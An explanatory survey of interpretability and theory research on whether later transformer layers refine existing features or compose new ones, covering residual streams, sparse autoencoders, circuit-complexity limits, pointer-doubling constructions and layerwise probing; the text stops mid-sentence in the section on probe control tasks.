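# Do Deeper Layers of Language Models Refine Existing Features or Create New Ones?

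## What it means for a layer to refine a feature or create one

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3. The layers all have the same design, but training determines what each one does, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out a particular layer's role.

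Researchers disagree about what the later layers do. One view is that they adjust what earlier layers have worked out, making an existing description of the text or guess at the next token a little stronger or more exact. The other is that they combine earlier results into things the model had not represented before, so that more depth allows a longer chain of reasoning. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask whether deeper models compose features into computations that shallow models cannot perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. They start from mixed evidence. Most middle layers can be removed without much harm to the output, yet researchers who trace individual computations keep finding mechanisms that run through several layers. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount of it arises because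 "refine" and "new" mean different things in different experiments.

### What a layer adds to the residual stream

Write $h_l$ for the vector that a token has on entering layer $l$. The layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each adds its output to the vector:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

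Layer $l$ adds an attention output $a_l$ and an MLP output $m_l$ to the vector $h_l$, so $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$. Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP applies a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication to each token separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

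Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. The paper reports MLP neurons that seem to do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect of neurons that cancel what they read. *Talking Heads* traces a case of such communication in two language models, where some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

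Each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer that contributes nothing leaves every earlier result in place. In an older, purely sequential network, each layer replaces its input. Addition therefore favours small adjustments, but a layer can still add an entirely new feature.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this word names an animal". Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in activation space. If features $1, 2, \dots$ are active with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the stream holds the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. They consider three definitions and tentatively prefer the one in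 which features are properties that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

Models appear to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. They do this by using directions that are only almost at right angles. An active feature then also looks like a weak activation of many others, but this interference is tolerable because most features are inactive most of the time. In the toy experiments, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were always active, but stored more when they were rarely active, with a nonlinear output step filtering out some of the noise.

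Superposition means that nobody can read the features off the individual coordinates of the stream. The standard instrument for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation computes how active each dictionary feature is, with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. The second rebuilds the vector. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a decoder direction, the vector that one feature contributes when it is active. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), for example, used dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the 2,304-dimensional stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.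 Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. An SAE feature is therefore a unit that helps rebuild the vector accurately with few active features. Often it is also a unit of the model's own computation, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

### One feature through five layers

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are present by layer 6, each either absent (0) or active (1), with directions $u_a$ and $u_b$. A neuron in the MLP of layer 6 computes

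$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

where ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If both features are active the neuron outputs 1; with one of them or neither it outputs 0. It writes $c$ along a fresh direction $u_c$, and the stream now carries a feature meaning "$a$ and $b$". (The gate is only as good as its inputs. If $a$ could reach 2, the neuron would fire on $a$ alone.)

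The feature $c$ is new in the sense that later layers can read it from a single direction after layer 6. It adds no information, because $a$ and $b$ already determine it. The forum post *Some additional SAE thoughts* makes the general point that information about the input cannot grow from layer to layer, but layers can make particular functions of the input easy to extract linearly. Before layer 6, no linear readout yields $c$, because the value of any function $p + qa + rb$ at $(1,1)$ is the sum of its values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ minus its value at $(0,0)$. For "$a$ and $b$", this gives 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

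A classifier that adds $a$ and $b$ and then applies a threshold of 1.5 can detect the conjunction before layer 6. An experimenter who used this classifier as a probe would conclude that the feature was already present, though the model had not yet computed it.

Later layers can do several things with $c$. The table shows what happens to $c$ on a text where $a=b=1$, assuming all directions are exactly perpendicular. The last column gives the cosine between what the layer adds and the stream before the addition.

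| Layer | What the layer adds | Result | Kind of change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $u_c$ | $c$ appears at strength 1 | Creation | 0 |
| 7 | Nothing | $c$ persists | Pass-through | none |
| 8 | $0.5\,u_c$ | $c$ rises to 1.5 | Refinement | 0.58 |
| 9 | $1.5\,(v_c - u_c)$ | $c$ keeps its strength but now lies along $v_c$ | Refinement (feature drift) | −0.51 |
| 10 | Two special cases of $c$, each in its own direction | "$c$ with $d$" or "$c$ without $d$" appears | Borderline | 0 |

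Csordás and colleagues use this cosine as a quick test on real models. A value near zero suggests that a layer writes new features, a positive value suggests that it strengthens existing ones, and a negative value suggests that it erases them. They warn that superposition makes the cosine harder to interpret, and that when a layer does several things at once, its other effects can mask the new features it writes. Layer 9 suggests a third problem, since a feature that only changes direction registers as erasure.

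The stream vector grows longer as layers add to it, and Norm scales it back down before each layer reads it, so a feature that no layer touches gradually becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. Layer 8 might therefore be strengthening $c$ only enough to keep it readable.

The first part of this story follows a hypothetical example from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, where a feature that is the "and" of two others forms in the MLPs of two nearby layers and then persists. They point out that separate dictionaries for each layer would list 13 features when there are only three, because each dictionary would count the same features again. The number of features in each layer is therefore a poor guide to how many the model creates.

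Layer 10 is harder to classify. Let $d$ be some other feature, say "this is a legal text". The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c + d - 1.5)$ fires only when $c$ and $d$ are both present, and it has the same form as the neuron that created $c$. This specialisation is creation by its arithmetic, but by meaning it looks like refinement, since the result is still a kind of $c$. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found real examples when they compared feature activations across the layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. One feature in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a related feature in layer 4 responds to evidence in court.

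They also found pairs that resemble the gate in layer 6. A layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features had also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with an emphasis on Estonia. This looks like a conjunction, but the second parent feature was already partly about Estonia, so the layer 2 feature could equally be called a sharper version of it. The measure is also a correlation, and when the researchers switched features off to test the links, they were often but not always causal.

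The choice of dictionary can also make refinement hard to tell from creation. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an SAE's penalty, which rewards using few features at a time, conflicts with nested concepts, such as "punctuation mark" with "comma" and "question mark" beneath it. The penalty can distort how a dictionary separates the broad concept from the narrower ones. According to the forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, about 65% of the features in larger SAEs repeat or split features of a smaller SAE trained on the same activations, and 35% capture something the smaller one lacked. So when one layer has a broad feature and the next has three narrow ones, either the model or the second dictionary may have split it. A reasonable rule is that the layer refined the feature if scaling or turning $c$ would give the same result,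 and computed something, however modest, if it had to bring in $d$.

### Copies, and changes that only touch the prediction

Attention can also move a feature from one token to another. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper, an attention head adds the vector $\sum_j A_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j$ to token $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's reading and writing matrices. A feature with direction $u_a$ at token $j$ therefore arrives at token $i$ with direction $W_OW_Vu_a$, which may not resemble $u_a$. Someone who looks only at token $i$ may then see an unfamiliar direction become active, even though the model had already computed the feature at token $j$.

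Laptev and colleagues classify a feature by taking its decoder direction after a layer and finding its nearest match in three other dictionaries, which cover the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, they treat the feature as carried over. If the earlier stream and either the MLP or attention output match, the layer probably processed the feature. If the MLP or attention output matches but the earlier stream doesn't, the feature is a candidate newborn. If nothing matches, it stays unexplained. Under this scheme, a feature that was copied but changed direction would count as newborn.

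Still, attention can help create features. By copying information between tokens, it often gives the MLP an input it needs. For example, if $a$ is at one token and $b$ is at the next, the MLP can combine them only after attention brings them into the same residual stream. Attention heads can also build directly on each other's outputs. Elhage and colleagues found that "induction heads", which explain how their small attention-only models learn from patterns earlier in the text, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

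The other distinction is based on what a change is for. Feature refinement alters a feature that later layers may use. Prediction refinement alters the next-token probabilities without producing anything that later computation needs, as when a late layer pushes the stream slightly towards the output direction for "Tallinn". The two classifications overlap, so creating a new feature can also count as prediction refinement. For example, a neuron in the last layer could compute "$a$ and $b$", which was absent from the stream until then, and use it only to raise the score of one word. This would be prediction refinement even though the feature is new, because no layer remains to build on it. When Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of a model mostly refines, they mean that it refines the output distribution rather than computing reusable intermediate results. Their finding could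 therefore be correct even if new features appear in late layers.

### Where the competing accounts come from

The idea that depth means hierarchy came to machine learning from the study of vision. Neurons in early visual areas respond to edges and bars in a small patch of the visual field, deeper ones to simple shapes, and still deeper ones to whole objects. Designers of image networks borrowed this scheme, and in 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of such a network respond to and found that the features grew more abstract with depth. "Hierarchy" in this sense means only that the model computes some features from others. It doesn't imply that features also cluster into modules, which are groups that interact more among themselves than with other features.

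Residual networks, which introduced the additive update to image recognition in 2015, fitted the scheme badly. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two trained image classifiers. In VGG, a conventional network of 15 layers, any deletion brought accuracy down to chance. In a residual network of 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, hardly any deletion made a visible difference, and shuffling blocks raised the error only gradually. They explained this by unrolling the update. Two blocks give

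$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

and since the signal can pass through or around each block, $n$ blocks contain $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 still leaves $2^{44}$, and the error stayed around 0.2. Hence the comparison with an ensemble, a committee of many small networks whose answers average out.

The committee picture has limits. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear, its output doesn't separate into one part due to $y_0$ and another due to $f_1(y_0)$, so the paths aren't strictly independent. Also, most of the training signal came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which is deep enough for a good deal of composition.

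Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, looked at the same deletion results and proposed the refinement account. A group of successive blocks works on one set of features: the first block supplies a rough estimate, and the others improve it while "preserving feature identity". If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ the value it is heading for, the estimates should be right on average:

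$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

On 5,000 images, a 50-layer residual network met this condition in three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. But the test is lenient. By the derivation in the same paper, the condition holds whenever the blocks' additions average zero, which could happen even if a block overwrote a feature with something unrelated. The spread should also shrink in almost any additive stack if the end of the stage serves as the target, because fewer additions remain after each block.

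Greff and colleagues place hierarchy at the boundaries between stages, where an image network changes the size of its vectors and, on their account, moves to a new level of representation. A transformer has no such boundaries, since its stream keeps the same width throughout. Their account therefore doesn't carry over to language models intact, and applying it there requires explaining where new levels come from, if anywhere. There is a hint of this difficulty in their own small language experiment. The model with plain residual layers reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 91.3, hardly better than the 92.6 with an ordinary layer, while versions with a learned gate that could discard old values reached about 79. They took this to mean that language requires some features to change drastically depending on others.

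Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a different formal meaning. Let $F_j(h_j)$ be what block $j$ adds and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For small additions,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

so training encourages each block to move the representation in a direction that lowers the loss, much like a step of gradient descent. In image classifiers the cosine between a block's addition and the gradient was indeed negative throughout, and more so in the higher blocks. Those blocks made small changes, and many of the images they corrected had been only just on the wrong side of the decision. In two of the four architectures the first blocks behaved quite differently. They changed the representation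 by up to twice its own length, and removing them was catastrophic. The conclusion was a division of labour, with representation learning concentrated low in the stack and refinement above.

This is closer to prediction refinement than to anything about feature identity. A negative cosine is consistent with both accounts, because a block can lower the loss by writing a useful new feature or by sharpening an old one. The main evidence is the small size of the later changes and the mild effect of deletion.

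*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of what layers do in language models into three regimes. In compositional assembly, layers build features hierarchically. In procedural assembly, layers take small steps along a smooth path, and more layers make the steps finer. In ensemble averaging, many layers approximate the same transformation with different errors, which partly cancel. The paper also allows for a mixture, in which groups of layers have distinct roles and averaging happens within each group. A four-stage account of inference, which puts feature building before prediction, similarly divides the layers into groups. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) adds that depth only makes sequential computation possible, and that dependencies between layers develop during pretraining. If so, whether deeper layers refine features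 or create them could differ between two models with the same architecture.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Deleting or swapping layers | Matching features across layers | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical composition | Harm to whatever later layers build on the missing one; order matters | Some later features have no earlier twin and derive from several parents | Later steps of a problem run in later layers; longer problems occupy more of them |
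| Iterative refinement | A mild loss of quality; neighbours partly interchangeable | The same features recur, stronger, sharper or turned | The same layers do the work, though estimates may take longer to settle |
| Ensemble of shallow paths | Error rises smoothly with the number of layers removed | Many layers write similar contributions | No shift towards later layers |

The predictions about deletion separate the accounts less well than the contrast with VGG suggests, because a residual network can compose features across layers and still not collapse when one layer is deleted. In the worked example, deleting layer 7 doesn't affect $c$. Deleting layer 6 removes $c$, but this worsens predictions only on texts that contain both $a$ and $b$, and an average over ordinary text could easily miss the effect. Feature matching has a similar weakness, because a layer can compose new features while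 keeping the old ones. A model might carry nine in ten features through a layer unchanged, even if all of the layer's important computation goes into the remaining tenth.

Comparing models of different depth distinguishes these possibilities more clearly. Liu and colleagues argue that if layers assemble a hierarchy, a shallow and a deep model should match at the same layer number, counted from the bottom, and the deep model's extra layers should add further levels on top. The deep model should make a smaller change at each layer if layers refine or average.

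Problems that need several steps provide the most direct evidence about composition. Within a single forward pass, a transformer can't send a result back to an earlier layer, so a step that depends on an earlier answer must run in a later layer than the one that produced it. Csordás and colleagues infer that a model that breaks problems into parts should use more of its layers as the chain of dependent steps grows. Showing that a model does this would require finding intermediate answers that appear in order, each in time for the next step to use it. A prediction that settles later on hard inputs wouldn't be enough, because that is also consistent with refinement.

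## Theory: which computations need depth

A transformer with $L$ layers can follow a chain of at most $L$ dependent lookups for each token, because each lookup needs a later layer than the one before. To follow a longer chain, the model has to generate intermediate tokens and take them as input, since each new token gets another pass through all the layers. But a problem that takes more than $L$ steps by hand may still fit into $L$ layers, because each layer does many operations in parallel. For example, attention can average a thousand numbers in one layer, while a person would need a thousand additions.

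### Transformers as circuits

Complexity theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and the depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows how to replace each layer of a transformer with a few levels of threshold gates. If the model has $d$ layers and stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits on inputs of $n$ tokens, a circuit of depth

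$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

can simulate it, where $d_\oplus$ is the depth of a circuit that adds up $n$ such numbers. Since $d_\oplus$ is a constant, a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so a transformer of fixed depth can't solve anything outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ on inputs of every length. Under standard conjectures, the problems outside it include deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and keeping track of a state that changes with every word, such as the order of a few cards through a long series of shuffles.

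*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that an $L$-layer language model can't compose functions through $L$ sequential steps if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$. Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the width, $p$ the bits per number and $n$ the input length in tokens. Because the exponent is so small, the bound applies only to enormous inputs. For a single layer with $Hdp = 1{,}000$, the input must have at least $10^{48}$ tokens. Working through a case is an easier way to see how many layers a problem of ordinary size takes.

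### Following pointers one at a time and by doubling

Suppose that each token in a text points to one earlier token, and that the pointers from token A lead along the route

A → F → C → H → B → G → D → I → E.

The task is to find where A ends up after $k$ hops. The obvious method is for A to look up one pointer per layer, but all the tokens can instead do lookups in parallel. In one layer, A reads F's pointer and finds C, two hops from A, while C finds B, two hops from C. In the next layer, A reads C's result and reaches B, four hops from A. By then B has the result of its own four hops, so one more lookup takes A to E, eight hops from A.

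The table shows which destination A has found after each layer, assuming that the model spends its first two layers finding the pointers.

| Layer | One hop at a time | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | F (1 hop) | F (1 hop) |
| 3 | C (2 hops) | C (2 hops) |
| 4 | H (3 hops) | B (4 hops) |
| 5 | B (4 hops) | E (8 hops) |
| 9 | E (8 hops) | finished |

Following $k$ hops one at a time takes $k+1$ layers, while doubling takes $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$, so 16 hops take 17 layers with the first method and 6 with the second. (If $k$ isn't a power of two, the token also keeps a partial result. It reaches five hops, for example, by adding one hop to four.) Both methods compose lookups, since every lookup after the first depends on an earlier result. But under doubling, A never holds H, G, D or I. An experimenter who searched A's residual stream for every stop on the route, in order, would find half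 of them missing and might wrongly conclude that the model had reached the answer without composing lookups.

The doubling construction comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, where the pointers are implicit, with each letter pointing to whatever followed its last earlier occurrence. They also argue that no small transformer can do much better, assuming a conjecture about how many rounds of communication a group of computers with little memory needs to tell one large ring from two smaller ones. They trained models with 2 to 6 layers on sequences of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns corresponded to the intermediate destinations in the construction, so on this task, at least, the models learned the doubling method.

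### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

Doubling works for more than pointers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers whose depth grows with $\log n$ can solve both of the problems that seem to be out of reach at fixed depth. For paths in a network, let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that some path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

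$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

and each round doubles the length of path that the model can detect. For tracking a state, each word acts as a function from the old state to the new one. The model can combine neighbouring words into pairs, then pairs into fours, without knowing the state at the start of each group.

The paper's constructions need $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers to track a state over $n$ words and $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ for a network of $n$ points. A 32-layer model could therefore handle 64 words or 128 points, and an 80-layer model 262,144 words or about 2.1 billion points. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 words because it does not round the logarithm up. The network figures make the method look more practical than it is, because the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as workspace, which is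 about two million for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. A transformer of fixed depth stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length $n$. It also stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if it can write out a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $\log n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal checked the prediction for state tracking by training models to follow sequences of permutations of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence that the best training run at each size could follow with 95% accuracy. Depth $d$ and length $n$ fitted $d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$, so doubling the length required about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. By this fit, going from 6 layers to 24 raises the length from about 23 tokens to about 310. At six layers, each doubling of width added only about seven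 tokens. The fit uses only the best runs on a pure state-tracking task, so it describes what training can achieve when doing well on the data depends on depth and little else.

### When one result changes what to extract next

In the pointer example, the information a token receives in one layer determines which position it should attend to in the next. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, propose this dependence as the general condition for depth to help. They study in-context learning, where a model works out a rule from examples in its prompt, and they compare models under a fixed communication budget. Each layer computes $d$ numbers, each an average over all the examples, so $L$ layers extract $M = dL$ numbers. One model may extract all $M$ numbers in a single layer, while another extracts one number in each of $M$ layers.

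Let $\Phi_\ell$ be everything extracted by layer $\ell$, $\lambda$ a rule for what to extract next, and $\varphi$ the outcome. The lowest expected final error $V_\ell$ then satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard equation for making decisions in sequence:

$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell) = \min_{\lambda}\big\langle V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell \oplus \varphi)\big\rangle$$

The brackets average over possible outcomes, and $\oplus$ appends the outcome to the record. Depth helps only if the best $\lambda$ changes with $\Phi_\ell$. Otherwise, the model could choose every measurement in advance and make them all in one layer. The equation is too hard to solve in most cases, so Raj and Reddy work out two versions of linear regression, in which the model must infer a vector $\theta$ from examples of $y = \theta^\top x + \text{noise}$.

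In one version, $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution, so the uncertainty that remains after a measurement depends on which direction the model measured but not on the value it found. The model does best by measuring the $M$ directions in which $\theta$ varies most, and one layer can do that.

In the other version, each possible $\theta$ encodes a path down a binary tree of eight levels, with one coordinate for each branching point. Only the coordinates on the path are nonzero, and the sign of each gives the next turn. A deep model can measure the top coordinate, use its sign to choose the next coordinate to measure, and repeat, so $M$ measurements reveal $M$ turns. A single layer that measures coordinates from the top down has to cover every branch, so seven measurements reveal only three turns.

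The single layer can do better, though, by adding up all the coordinates at one level. Only one of them is nonzero, so the sum reveals the turn. Without noise, this would reveal as many turns as the deep strategy. With noise, the sum also includes the noise from every other branching point, and in the tested setting the signal is lost after about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the deep strategy. Depth therefore has a real advantage in this example, but a narrower one than the tree picture suggests. It comes from excluding the noise from branches that earlier layers have ruled out.

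Trained models behaved much as predicted. On the Gaussian version, an $M$-layer model and one-layer models with and without MLPs reached about the same error. On the tree, the one-layer model with MLPs matched the best strategy that Raj and Reddy could find for measurements fixed in advance, and the deep model did better. It still did worse than the step-by-step strategy, and neither longer prompts nor larger MLPs closed the gap.

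They also tested the mechanism by replacing the settings that determine what the deep model extracts. From some layer onwards, they used settings recorded on a prompt for a different $\theta$ instead. The error rose sharply if the two paths parted near the top of the tree and the swap started at an early layer, but hardly at all if the paths were close or the swap started late. So what the later layers extracted depended on the earlier results.

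The theory leaves out softmax attention, which lets a token select one other token, so pointer-following is an analogy and not a special case of the theory. The theory does show that refinement and composition can be the same process. Every layer refines an estimate of one quantity, $\theta$, and a researcher tracking that estimate would see it grow steadily more precise. But each measurement depends on the previous one, and a shallow model with the same budget does worse.

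### The same steps over more layers

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses data generated hierarchically. A hidden symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on through four levels, which gives a sentence of 16 tokens. Its two artificial languages share the upper rules and differ in the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree.

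The optimal way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation. This algorithm works up from the tokens, computing probabilities for the hidden symbols above them, and then down the branch that leads to the next token. A tree of $L$ levels takes $L-1$ steps up and $L$ steps down, or $2L-1$ in all (seven for a four-level tree). Each step needs the result of the one before.

If successive layers correspond to successive steps of the algorithm, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers, where the residual stream contains beliefs about the shared upper symbols. Eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern. This is weak evidence on its own, because any model that converts two languages into a common form and back would also show a peak in the middle. Linear maps could also recover the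 algorithm's beliefs from about the layers where the theory places them, which is more specific evidence but doesn't prove that the model uses those beliefs.

Doshi and colleagues then varied the number of layers. Transformers with more than the seven layers that the algorithm requires stretched the same profile over the whole stack. If seven steps were spread over 28 layers, each layer would complete about a quarter of a step, so its change to the stream would be small and deleting it might do little damage. By those measures the model would seem to be refining, but each step would still build on the last, and the computation would be just as hierarchical as in seven layers. Linear maps between a shallow and a deep model, or a law in which loss falls inversely with depth, can therefore suggest that extra layers add no new kinds of computation, but they don't show that the shared computation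 isn't compositional.

The theory also suggests a way to isolate what a layer contributes. Much of the stream consists of earlier results kept for later use, so Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the layer before, and called the remainder layerwise novelty. At most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two openly available language models, novelty was more similar between English sentences and their Polish or Romanian translations than the full stream was. The subtraction removes features that pass through unchanged, and it would also remove a feature that only changed direction in a consistent way. A conjunction like "$a$ and $b$" would remain, since it isn't a linear function of what came before. A nonlinear change in the strength of an old feature would also remain, so novelty doesn't consist purely of new features.

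### What training finds

Theorems about depth establish that suitable weights exist, or that none do. Which of the possible computations a model learns depends on its data. In the artificial languages, the tree always has the same shape, so the last layer can take a shortcut and do the whole downward pass at once. Models tended to learn this shortcut when the two languages were kept separate in training. When one phrase in ten came from the other language, models with the same architecture learned the full sequence of steps instead.

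Models also differ in whether they learn to use doubling. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts and on questions of two to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" To see where a four-hop model used each intermediate person, they replaced the final token's stream with one from a question in which only that person differed. The first person mattered mostly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in deeper layers. The model was looking up one hop after another, whereas Sanford and colleagues' models used doubling.

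Yao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. The relations come before the name in the question, so to shorten the chain a model would have to combine the relations before knowing whom they apply to, and pass the combined rule on through attention. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the name, $k$ hops need

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for some sets of relations. The number of layers does grow in proportion to $k$, but the constant is tiny. With the 12 heads and width of 768 in GPT-2 small, at 16 bits per number, the bound demands one extra layer per 1.2 million hops. It can't be the reason that a four-hop model works one hop at a time, which probably has more to do with what gradient descent finds easy to learn.

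Even that method took a lot of data to learn. About 20,000 two-hop questions were enough on the larger dataset, but three-hop questions required ten times as many and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. Introducing the easier questions first cut the four-hop requirement to five times the two-hop amount.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points out the tension between theory that treats depth as a bottleneck and measurements in which later layers contribute little. Both can be right, because a 32-layer model may have enough layers for a long chain of dependent steps but never have learned one, if doing so would seldom have improved its predictions in training. Or it may have learned one that runs only on the few inputs that need it.

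## Decoding what intermediate layers represent

To find out what a trained model has computed by a given layer, researchers record the residual stream there and try to predict something from it. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier. If a probe can tell that a word is a verb from layer 5 but not from layer 2, the layers in between have made that property easier to read. Another tool, the lens, turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. Both tools show what a layer's activations contain, which is easy to confuse with what the layer itself has computed.

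### Probes and the language pipeline

A linear probe assigns each label a score that is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, and picks the label with the highest score. The experimenter freezes the model, fits a separate probe at each layer, and compares their accuracy on examples held out from the fitting. Let each row of $X$ be the stream vector of one word, and let each row of $Y$ mark that word's correct label with a 1. One common recipe then gives the weights in a single step:

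$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The scores for a new word with vector $h$ are $hW$.

The classic result of this kind concerns BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested its 24-layer version on eight labelling tasks. Instead of probing layers one by one, they gave each classifier a weighted sum of layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it, and measured the gain $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ in score from adding layer $\ell$. The average layer at which a task gets solved is then

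$$\bar E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, if the score rose by 10 points at layer 2 and by 5 at layer 8, the average would be $(20+40)/15 = 4$.

In BERT, parts of speech could be decoded first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran its processing steps in the same order, each using the previous one's output, but BERT followed the order only on average. Most of the gains came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shallow statistics being enough for many examples. 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct before the first layer. A task may therefore seem to belong to early layers simply because more of its examples are easy.

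The order also doesn't show that BERT computes the later properties from the earlier ones. In one sentence, an earlier property seemed to depend on a later one. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. This is hard to classify in the terms of the earlier worked example, because the model seems to have corrected an existing answer, which sounds like refinement, but apparently by using another result, which is composition.

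### Control tasks

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended this kind of work to 25 models and six languages. They probed for a word's lexeme, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, the accuracy of linear probes for the lexeme started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. It fell most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. In most languages, accuracy on inflection stayed near 0.9 or above at all layers.

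Each layer has its own probe, so steady accuracy shows only that the information is still there. The curve would look the same if the feature had changed direction at every layer, so these results don't establish that one feature passes through while another fades.

A probe can also score well by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where they compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. The experimenter gives every distinct word a random label, trains an identical probe on those labels, and subtracts:

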